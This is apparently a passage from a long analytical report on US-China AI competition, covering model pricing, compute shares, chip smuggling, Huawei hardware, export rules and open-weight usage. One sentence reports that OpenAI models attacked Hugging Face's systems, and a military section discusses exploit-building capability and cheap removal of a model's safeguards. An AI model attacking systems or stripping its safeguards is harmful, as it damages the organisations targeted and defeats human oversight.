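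A Western company can thus offer V4 Pro at about the same price as DeepSeek does, using Western electricity and without Chinese subsidies. This is good evidence that most of V4 Pro's present low price comes from the model itself. It is weaker evidence of how V4 Pro compares with American models, because other hosts can't get the weights of GPT-5.6 Luna, so we can't see what they would charge to run it.

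Hardware costs suggest that the hosts aren't losing money to win customers. DeepInfra charges $1.30 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens, which averages $1.44 per million for requests with eight input tokens per output token. SemiAnalysis estimated that serving this mix costs $0.30 to $0.45 per million tokens if the host keeps its chips busy. It had earlier estimated that well-equipped hosts of DeepSeek R1 could earn gross margins from tens of percent to more than 80 percent, according to a summary on the industry forum SemiWiki.

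### Whether Chinese prices are below cost

The same measurements allow a rough check on DeepSeek's prices. In June, DeepSeek charged $0.435 for fresh input and $0.87 for output. In November, its peak-hour prices were $1.32 and $3.96. The table compares these prices with hardware costs for two kinds of work. The costs for the H200, an older Nvidia chip, come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*.

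| Chip and mix of input to output | Hardware cost per million tokens | DeepSeek's price, June | DeepSeek's peak price, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 8 to 1 | $0.30–0.45 | $0.48 | $1.61 |
| H200, 1 to 1 | $0.92–1.09 | $0.65 | $2.64 |

In June, DeepSeek's price would have barely covered the cost of renting B200 chips and wouldn't have covered the cost of owning H200s. Its prices for agent work were just as close to cost. UK AISI's figure of $1.19 for 100 million tokens is about 1.2 cents per million, while SemiAnalysis puts the hardware cost of such work at about 0.8 to 1.8 cents per million, depending on the chip. These prices left little or nothing to cover staff, research or idle machines.

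In November, even half the peak price was well above the hardware cost in both rows. So DeepSeek may have sold V4 Pro at or below cost for part of 2026, but it probably doesn't now. This comparison is rough because DeepSeek may use other chips, including Huawei's, and may run them with larger batches and slower answers than SemiAnalysis assumed. Its chips and electricity may also cost less or more than an American cloud company's.

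Moonshot doesn't appear to be selling K3 below the cost of running it. When 90 percent of input is cached, it charges an average of $0.57 per million input tokens, five times the highest hardware cost that SemiAnalysis found for agent work, plus $15 per million output tokens. However, the margin also has to cover the cost of training.

Subsidies could still be hidden in the price of chips, land or power, and company accounts would be better evidence than price lists. But DeepSeek's pricing changes don't fit well with a plan to undercut American rivals whatever the losses. It raised V4 Pro's prices after the summer and now charges more when demand is highest, which makes more sense for a company short of chips than for one with idle chips.

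## How much compute China has, and where it is

DeepSeek's pricing suggests that it is short of chips, yet data centers in three inland regions were using less than a third of their capacity, according to the report Luong cites. DeepSeek can be short of chips while others sit idle, because a chip is of little use to a developer if it needs unfamiliar software or is too far from the other chips working on the same job.

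### Each country's share

Researchers usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and a chip with half its peak speed counts as half an H100.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. This is the newest estimate of national shares, and it is based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. Epoch AI had earlier added up the performance of known clusters, groups of chips that work together. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures China's share by electric power, using Epoch AI's records of who owns which chips.

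| Method | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Customs records and domestic production | 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Chip ownership, in electric power | 2026 | – | about 11% |

The lower figures for 2026 don't show that China's share fell, because the methods differ. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the cluster data, warned that the data include only verified Chinese systems, so the Chinese totals are lower bounds. Measuring by power probably overstates China's compute a little, since many of its chips do less arithmetic per watt.

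Smuggling makes estimates of China's compute much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If both figures refer to about the same date, China had 12 percent of the world's AI compute. The share would be 9 percent with the low estimate of smuggling and 17 percent with the high one.

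Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China using two methods. One started from allegations that chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. The other used the number of black-market sellers in China and the volumes they trade. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially.

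Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. However, servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and from this Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) infer in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that many contain AI chips. They estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

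National shares also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including rented and smuggled chips. The United States has about six times as much by that measure, slightly less than the sevenfold gap in the customs data.

The gap between individual labs can be much wider. In January, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). American compute is highly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. If China has a seventh of America's compute and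 divides it among many developers, it may have no lab with close to a seventh of what OpenAI uses.

### Chips from Nvidia and Huawei

Before the export controls, Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By July 2026, Chinese chips had more than half of the market, but developers still trained their best models on Nvidia chips, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

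Nvidia can legally sell some advanced chips to China. In January, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, changed its licensing policy for some of them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing reportedly urged some companies to pause their H200 purchases and use Chinese chips. In September, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reported that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licenses existed.

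Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in compute is wider, at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. On these estimates, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

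Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. The leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory placed beside the part of the chip that calculates. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before then, but Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for this year's chips.

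| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei had no other HBM, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

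Huawei divides the work between its chips to save HBM. The 950PR is designed for reading input, which takes a lot of arithmetic per byte fetched from memory. Writing output depends more on memory speed, so Huawei reserves the faster memory for the 950DT.

More Chinese memory won't be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia, because Huawei's manufacturing partner can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's can. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for memory. That would be a large increase, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

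Other Chinese companies make AI chips in smaller numbers than Huawei, which made about 800,000 in 2025. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, reports that Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025 and that Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of the year.

The Chinese government aims to have 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Hart. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. An H100 can do about a million billion 16-bit operations per second, so if the target counts those, it equals roughly 10 million H100s. That is about five times what China had at the end of 2025, but less than half of what Nvidia is making this year. If the target counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 does twice as fast, it equals only about 5 million H100s.

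### Data centers in the west

In February 2022, eight months before the first American restrictions on AI chips, China's government approved a program called East Data, West Computing to build data centers inland and send work to them over fast networks. Most of the demand for computing comes from the crowded eastern cities, but land and power are cheaper inland.

The program wasn't designed mainly for AI. A year after it began, China had 633 large data centers and 14 national supercomputing centers, but only 60 centers specializing in AI, known in China as "intelligent computing" centers, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The program's capacity target for 2025 was 300 exaFLOPS at 32-bit precision. AI developers rarely use that format for most of a model's arithmetic, so the target can't be reliably converted into a number of AI chips.

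Simple counts of data centers are even less useful. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country. China would then have at most 542, fewer than the 633 large ones in Hanso's figures, so the two sources must define a data center differently.

One of the biggest AI sites in western China is Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Based on satellite images, company statements and other evidence, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has as much compute as 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

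DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data center in the same region. Each is about half as fast as an H100, so the site would have about as much compute as Horinger does now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek's order would take half of the year's production.

### Why distance matters more for training

China already has an experimental version of the national computing network that the AI Plus plan calls for. According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, the network opened in December 2025, connects 40 cities, and can reportedly reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl, which sells data-center services, doesn't present an independent test of that figure.

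How well such a network performs depends on the job. Suppose two data centers 1,243 miles (2,000 kilometers) apart serve users together, and each has a complete copy of Kimi K3. A request of 100,000 tokens is about half a megabyte of text. The signal takes about 10 milliseconds each way through optical fiber, which a user waiting several seconds for an answer won't notice. The two copies of the model don't need to communicate. However, the network should send a user's follow-up requests to the same site, because the stored keys and values for a long conversation can take up many gigabytes.

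Now suppose the two sites train K3 together:

1. Each site processes different text and calculates how every parameter should change.
2. The sites exchange these changes and combine them.
3. Both update their copies of the model and start the next step.

One set of changes to K3's 2.8 trillion parameters is 5.6 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes about seven and a half minutes. A training run has tens of thousands of steps or more, and 50,000 exchanges would take about 260 days. Faster connections can reduce the delay. Compression and less frequent exchanges can too, but these may make the model learn less from each step.

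Distance is an even bigger problem if the sites share one copy of a mixture-of-experts model. The chips then have to send tokens to experts in another city at many layers, and everything waits for the slowest connection. So the 98 percent figure is plausible for many separate jobs, but hard to believe for training a model as large as K3 unless the sites rarely exchange data.

Cunningham notes that much of reinforcement learning is closer to serving users than to pretraining, because separate copies of the model can attempt tasks independently. Scattered data centers could therefore help with post-training.

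### Joining many weaker chips

Within a single data center, Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and its next system, planned for the end of 2026, will link up to 8,192.

A system with 8,192 chips can't give every chip a full-speed connection to every other chip. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods in the whole system. Neighboring chips have fast connections, but data crossing the system passes through shared links that may be congested, so the system works well only if the software keeps most communication local. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the software does this.

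Cunningham found that Nvidia's GB300 generates about three times as much output as Huawei's 950DT when running models, and trains them eight to ten times as fast. It also has about twice as much memory. The gap is wider in training because training needs more raw arithmetic and constant communication, both of which are weaknesses of Huawei's chips. The 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300.

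Chinese chips can still train large models. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them without having to repeat any work. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible, though nobody outside Meituan can verify it. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

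Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of the new 950DT chips could pretrain a model like K3 in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on failures and efficiency. The same number of GB300s could do it in about five days. The final run is only a small part of the compute used to develop a model, so a lab would need a cluster like this for much of a year.

### Installed compute and used compute

A country's installed compute is the peak speed of all its chips added together. What developers get out of it is

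used compute = installed compute × share assigned to jobs × share of time making progress × share of peak speed reached

Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster in training reaches 30 percent of its peak speed and makes progress 40 to 75 percent of the time, losing the rest to failures and restarts. On these assumptions, the cluster delivers 12 to 23 percent of its installed compute. If a data center has assigned only a quarter of its chips to jobs, the whole site delivers 3 to 6 percent.

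American clusters also run well below their peak speed, so China's particular problem is more likely to be the share of its chips that developers can use.

One cause is the mix of incompatible software that Yu Xiaohui described. Leading AI labs have tested Nvidia's software, CUDA, for years, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Other Chinese chipmakers have their own systems, communication methods and number formats. According to Cunningham, chips from different makers can't simply be combined into one tightly coordinated training cluster. Software from SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can send separate jobs to different kinds of chips, which helps with serving models and running small experiments.

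China can have idle chips and a shortage at the same time because a lab that needs 20,000 identical chips in one building can't train its next model on 20,000 idle ones made by five companies and spread across ten cities. The lab could use the idle chips to serve customers, but only after adapting the model to each type of chip.

There appears to be no published national figure for how much of China's AI compute sits idle, and Luong's covers only three regions. Large AI companies probably use their own chips much more fully. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, while demand for DeepSeek's paid services was about 3 to 10 trillion a day. The smaller V4 Flash handles most of DeepSeek's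 agent traffic. Without it, the chips could easily have run out of capacity.

### Rented chips and the November rule

The US government says Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign cloud services, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). Renting let Chinese developers use chips that the United States wouldn't let them import. On November 19, 2026, BIS introduced a rule to restrict such rentals. According to the agency's press release (BIS, 2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in other countries to get around existing controls.

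The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires suppliers of advanced AI chips to get a license if they know the chips are for a data center providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centers already providing such compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires a license to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

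"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Based on Cunningham's estimate for K3, a cluster of that size would need about three years to pretrain such a model.

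The limit applies to a single data center or to several that are "linked", meaning they share resources and work as a unit. So Chinese companies might be able to rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would be enough to run models for users or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, but not to pretrain a large model. Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

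The rule has already affected the market. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips.

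A change like that would lengthen China's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose a lab's models are six months behind at release and American models improve steadily. If the lab releases a model every six months, its lag grows from six months to twelve before the next model arrives, averaging nine. If it releases one every year, the lag grows to eighteen months and averages twelve. However, the forecast is for only one lab, and a complete loss of access is the worst case.

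Rhodium Group modeled how American export policy would affect the gap in compute between the United States and China. If the United States enforces its controls on chip rental and smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s to China, its lead would grow from six times China's compute to twelve times in 2027. By 2030 the lead would reach 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but fall to five times if it grows quickly. If the United States instead lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, its lead would peak at seven times in 2027, then fall to five or three times, depending on how quickly Chinese production grows. Access to foreign chips therefore matters most over the next year or two, and China's own production matters more after that.

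### A strategy or a response to shortage

China clearly chose some parts of its system. The government started moving data centers west before it faced any shortage of AI chips, for land and energy reasons that would exist without one. Beijing has also chosen to make the shortage worse by discouraging companies from buying American chips. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao also sees Huawei's large clusters as a deliberate decision to compete on how well chips work together rather than on the speed of each one.

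But the companies that build the models say they are short of compute. Lin said in January that Alibaba was "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took up most of its compute and left little for research. Lambert had the impression that Chinese labs had compute to spare for training. That may have been true of startups, which serve far fewer people than Alibaba, but Moonshot ran short too once K3 became popular.

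Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at the same event as Lin that Chinese researchers are experts at "extracting as much as possible from as few GPUs as possible". He considered this a real skill, but said China also lacked the willingness to take risks on entirely new approaches. More chips alone wouldn't fix that, although labs with chips to spare could risk more failed experiments.

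Companies' choices are better evidence than their statements. Epoch AI reports that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. If the American account is right, Moonshot went to considerable trouble to get Blackwell chips despite controls in both countries. Nvidia could also connect thousands of chips as Huawei does, but because each of its chips is stronger, it has less reason to accept the extra power use, complexity and failures.

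Chinese developers spread work across many weaker chips mostly to cope with a shortage of stronger ones. Huawei and the Chinese government have turned this into a strategy, and the engineering may remain useful even if the shortage ends. The approach works much better for serving models than for training new ones, so it is stronger evidence that China can deploy AI widely than that Chinese labs can stay close to the frontier.

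## Whether open weights narrow the gap

A Chinese company that is short of chips can publish a model's weights and let other companies run the model on theirs. Wider availability could help China catch up, but people who argue about this often have different gaps in mind. A release such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash might narrow:

- the gap among Chinese labs, because weaker labs can reuse a stronger lab's work;
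- the gap between the best Chinese model and the best American one;
- the gap between the model most people use and the best model available.

The effect is clearest among Chinese labs. It is weakest at the frontier, because American companies can use anything that China publishes.

### Among Chinese labs

DeepSeek usually publishes a technical report with its weights, so rivals can read about a method and then check that it works. Chan (2026) told Congress in April that Z.ai and other Chinese labs had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, and that this had saved Z.ai much of the training DeepSeek had needed to develop it.

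Open weights also permit the original, fuller kind of distillation, because a lab that runs the model itself can read the model's token probabilities. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash under the MIT License, which doesn't forbid this.

Sharing has probably helped several Chinese labs stay competitive. But a release doesn't include the training data, the practice environments for reinforcement learning, or any chips, so labs that share methods can still produce models of very different quality. In October, for example, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was well ahead of GLM-5.3 on the Intelligence Index.

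### Between the best models of each country

An open-weight release narrows the gap with the United States only if it helps Chinese labs more than American ones. Luong expects this to happen as outside developers adapt the models and Chinese labs learn from the results. By March 2026, developers had published on Hugging Face more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. But a derivative may be only a small adaptation to one company's documents, so the number is a poor measure of how much Alibaba learned.

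Many of the gains also stay with whoever adapts the model. Harvey, an American legal technology company, post-trained Kimi K3 to make Harvey Tenet. Harvey says that Tenet beat K3 and the leading American models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on complex legal tasks (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Harvey is describing its own product, but if the claim is accurate, an American firm turned Chinese weights into a better legal tool than either country's general models. Moonshot would learn nothing from that unless Harvey published its method or shared its data. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, likewise built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, according to Slashdot.

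American labs can copy methods as well as weights. Luong credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularizing large mixture-of-experts models and step-by-step reasoning, both now standard in leading models. A developer that publishes a method therefore keeps its lead only until rivals adopt it.

In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models fell further behind after R1 came out, which suggests that openness alone can't close the gap. This doesn't prove that openness failed, because the lag might have grown even more if Chinese labs had kept their work secret.

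### Between everyday use and the frontier

Most people don't use the best model, even when they buy from the company that makes it. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to figures Nolan took from Ramp, an American corporate card and expense software company. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, argues that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. Comparing the two countries' best models therefore overstates the difference between the models that ordinary users in each country use.

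A cheap open model narrows the gap to the frontier for users who previously had a weaker model or none, but widens it for those who switch from Claude Opus 5.5 to V4.1 Flash to save money.

American businesses seem mostly to be adding open models to what they already buy. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) looks at customers of model-serving platforms, which host hundreds of models, including open and Chinese ones. In June, 96.4 percent of these businesses also used OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median among businesses that spend anything on AI. Kharazian thinks cheaper models let these firms do more with AI.

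In some clear cases, open models have also replaced closed ones. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document review, which it had previously done with Claude. A specialized model can match a much stronger general one at a single job, so a switch like this needn't reduce quality.

Kanitkar's estimate that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" suggests that many more firms could switch. The estimate comes from the business workflows that Larridin tracks, and the examples he gave Osmonbekov were GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K2.7, all weaker than K3. But "reasonably well" is a loose standard, and the estimate counts tasks without weighing their value. If the hardest quarter of tasks accounts for half the value of a company's engineering work, models that can do only the rest cover the other half.

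Sometimes a user can't get a closed model to do a job. After OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyze the attack with commercial American models, but safety filters blocked the logs because they contained working attack code. The best model available to them for the job was a Chinese one, GLM-5.2. They ran it on their own machines, which also kept the sensitive data inside the company.

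Open weights probably matter less to people who use chatbots for everyday questions. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) points out that free versions are so common that most users never encounter the price difference between American and Chinese models.

### What the usage figures count

Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter is large and recent. China Daily reported that V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens in the 30 days to October 7, 2026, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash about 55 trillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the whole marketplace grew from 7.18 trillion tokens in the week to November 24, 2025, when only one Chinese model was in the top nine, to 210 trillion in the week to November 22, 2026.

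News reports usually compare only the top nine models, which leaves out more than a third of the traffic and gives Chinese models a lead of almost six to one.

| Models on OpenRouter, week to November 22, 2026 | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese models in the top nine | 111.2 trillion | 53% |
| Three American models in the top nine | 19.2 trillion | 9% |
| All other models | 79.6 trillion | 38% |

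Even if every model outside the top nine were American, Chinese models would still lead, but only by 53 to 47 percent. Two versions of one developer's model, V4.1 Flash, accounted for 72 percent of the Chinese total.

OpenRouter is only one marketplace. Yicai Global notes that its count excludes developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own machines. Chu (2026), in the Global Times article *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, presented OpenRouter's weekly total of 172 trillion tokens as the number that "AI models worldwide" had processed.

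OpenRouter's data probably overstate the share of cheap models, because a company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, while a marketplace is most useful to developers who compare prices and switch often. The data also leave out a lot of Chinese use, including chatbots in China and downloaded models on private servers. A comparison of all the tokens served in each country would have to include these and count tokens by where the chips are, since an American host running DeepSeek's model adds to the output of American data centers.

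Tokens are an awkward unit because a token from a small, cheap model counts as much as one from Claude. OpenRouter also ranks models by how much customers spend on them. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that in coding, the category with the most spending, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of the money and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent.

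K3.1 Pro's second place is some of the best usage evidence that Chinese models compete on quality. It costs as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so a low price per token can't explain why customers spent more on it than on any OpenAI model. The comparison undercounts spending on OpenAI's models, though, because many of its customers buy from it directly.

According to Quartz (2026), US companies on OpenRouter sent more than 30 percent of their tokens to Chinese models in every week from February 8 to early July, with a peak of 46 percent. But Ramp found that only 5.8 percent of American businesses that spend on AI used any model-serving platform in June. Both figures can be right if a small group of heavy users buys many cheap tokens. Ramp's figure covers only its own customers and misses businesses that run Chinese models themselves or use them unknowingly inside another company's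 product.

Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of Hugging Face downloads from August 2024 to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8 percent, according to The Decoder. A count reported in 2026 put the Chinese share of a year's downloads at 41 percent. The two counts may not use the same method, but the rise is large enough that Chinese models almost certainly gained ground. The site counts only models that people can download, which excludes the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a server that fetches the same model every time it restarts can add many, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one.

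The Decoder also reports that 63 percent of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. This is better evidence that developers are building on Chinese models than download counts are, because someone had to adapt each one.

### Surveys and the count of 1,181 companies

Surveys of AI use don't settle whether China or the United States uses it more. CSIS cites one from 2024 in which 83 percent of Chinese organizations said they used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. It also cites Microsoft figures that put AI use among working-age people at 15.4 percent in China and 26.3 percent in the United States. The first comparison covers organizations and the second covers individuals, and an organization counts as a user even if only a few of its employees have tried the technology.

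RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China*, published on August 17, 2026, presents a dataset of 1,181 Chinese and American companies that develop AI, though it is often described as a survey. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) republished much of the text. About a fifth of the companies in each country build general-purpose models, and most of the rest make products for particular tasks or industries.

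The two countries' companies differ more in what they sell. According to Huxiu's *美智库* (2026), a Chinese adaptation of the RAND report, 61 percent of the American companies sell only software, compared with 26 percent of the Chinese ones. Chinese companies are more concentrated in robots, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy. This fits the argument that China is putting AI into physical products. But the dataset counts developers, so it can't show how many factories bought those products or whether the products use open-weight models.

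### Military use

Luong notes that China's 2017 AI plan encouraged the use of AI in the military as well as in manufacturing and health care. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report based on a seven-month investigation of Chinese AI models. One annex covers Z.ai, which it calls by its former name, Zhipu, and the Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military.

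Procurement records are an imperfect measure of how widely the PLA uses open models. A unit doesn't need a contract to download a model's weights, so records will mostly show the hardware and technical support it paid for. A tender that names a model shows only what the unit wanted to buy, which may never reach soldiers.

A Chinese company could give the PLA a model's weights without publishing them, so open release does more to expand access for others, including other countries' armed forces and criminals. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026.

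For much military work, wide use probably matters more than having the best model. Translating intercepted messages, planning supplies and maintaining equipment resemble civilian jobs that today's cheaper models can often do. A small model that runs on a vehicle or in a field headquarters also keeps working when the enemy cuts communications, unlike a stronger model in a distant data center.

Cyberattacks are different, because a model that finds a flaw nobody else has found can give its owner access to every system that has it. Even there, a weaker model can partly make up for lower ability with more attempts. Kimi K3 completed its simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. If K3's chance of success really is 10 percent each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

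1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

That is about the same as one attempt by the best American models. But a real defender may notice the failed attempts and block further ones, so top capability still matters most against well-defended targets.

Open release can also spread the most advanced capabilities, after a delay. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committee also says that anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. An American lead of a few months may allow enough time to fix many software flaws before such abilities spread.

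### What the developer gets back

Critics of releasing open weights object that when a foreign company runs a free Chinese model on its own chips, the developer gets neither money nor compute. The objection about money is weaker than it looks.

DeepSeek earns money by selling access to models that anyone can download. Nolan cites a report that its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times the total for 2025. Its API business, which sells access to developers, had a gross margin of 82.9 percent. That margin is hard to reconcile with the estimate, based on cloud companies' hardware costs, that DeepSeek sold V4 Pro at close to cost in June. Either DeepSeek's own costs were much lower, or other models and earlier months brought in most of the margin.

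DeepSeek still lost 715 million yuan over those seven months, so selling access doesn't yet pay for its research. It is seeking about $7.4 billion from investors, more than 100 times its revenue over the period. If popularity abroad helps it raise that money, the benefit could be far larger than what it earns from foreign customers. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers also rely on state investment funds and subsidized compute to keep operating at a loss.

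Moonshot was in early talks in August with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and was asking for up to 30 percent of their revenue from services based on its K3 model, Nolan reports. If a cloud company charged Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot would get up to $4.50 of that without using any of its own chips. Although such models are free to download, the committee notes that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

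Getting compute is harder, because export controls limit what a Chinese company can buy even when it has the money. Open release can still free some of a lab's own chips. Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips and needs 12,000 of them to serve its users. If other hosts take over half the traffic, the lab can move 6,000 chips to research, raising the number there from 8,000 to 14,000. This frees chips only if the lab would otherwise have served those users itself. Moonshot was turning away new subscribers after K3's launch, so it wouldn't have served some of the people who went to other hosts anyway.

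The developer may also lose usage data. When people use DeepSeek's own service, the company can see what they ask and where the model fails. A developer sees none of this when Thomson Reuters or Harvey runs its open model privately. Access to data was one of the unresolved issues in Moonshot's talks with the cloud companies.

China may also gain influence by releasing open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecom equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The committee also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Daniels and Dohmen (2026) take the risk seriously enough to recommend that the US government give open American models more support, in *Open Models,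 Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*.

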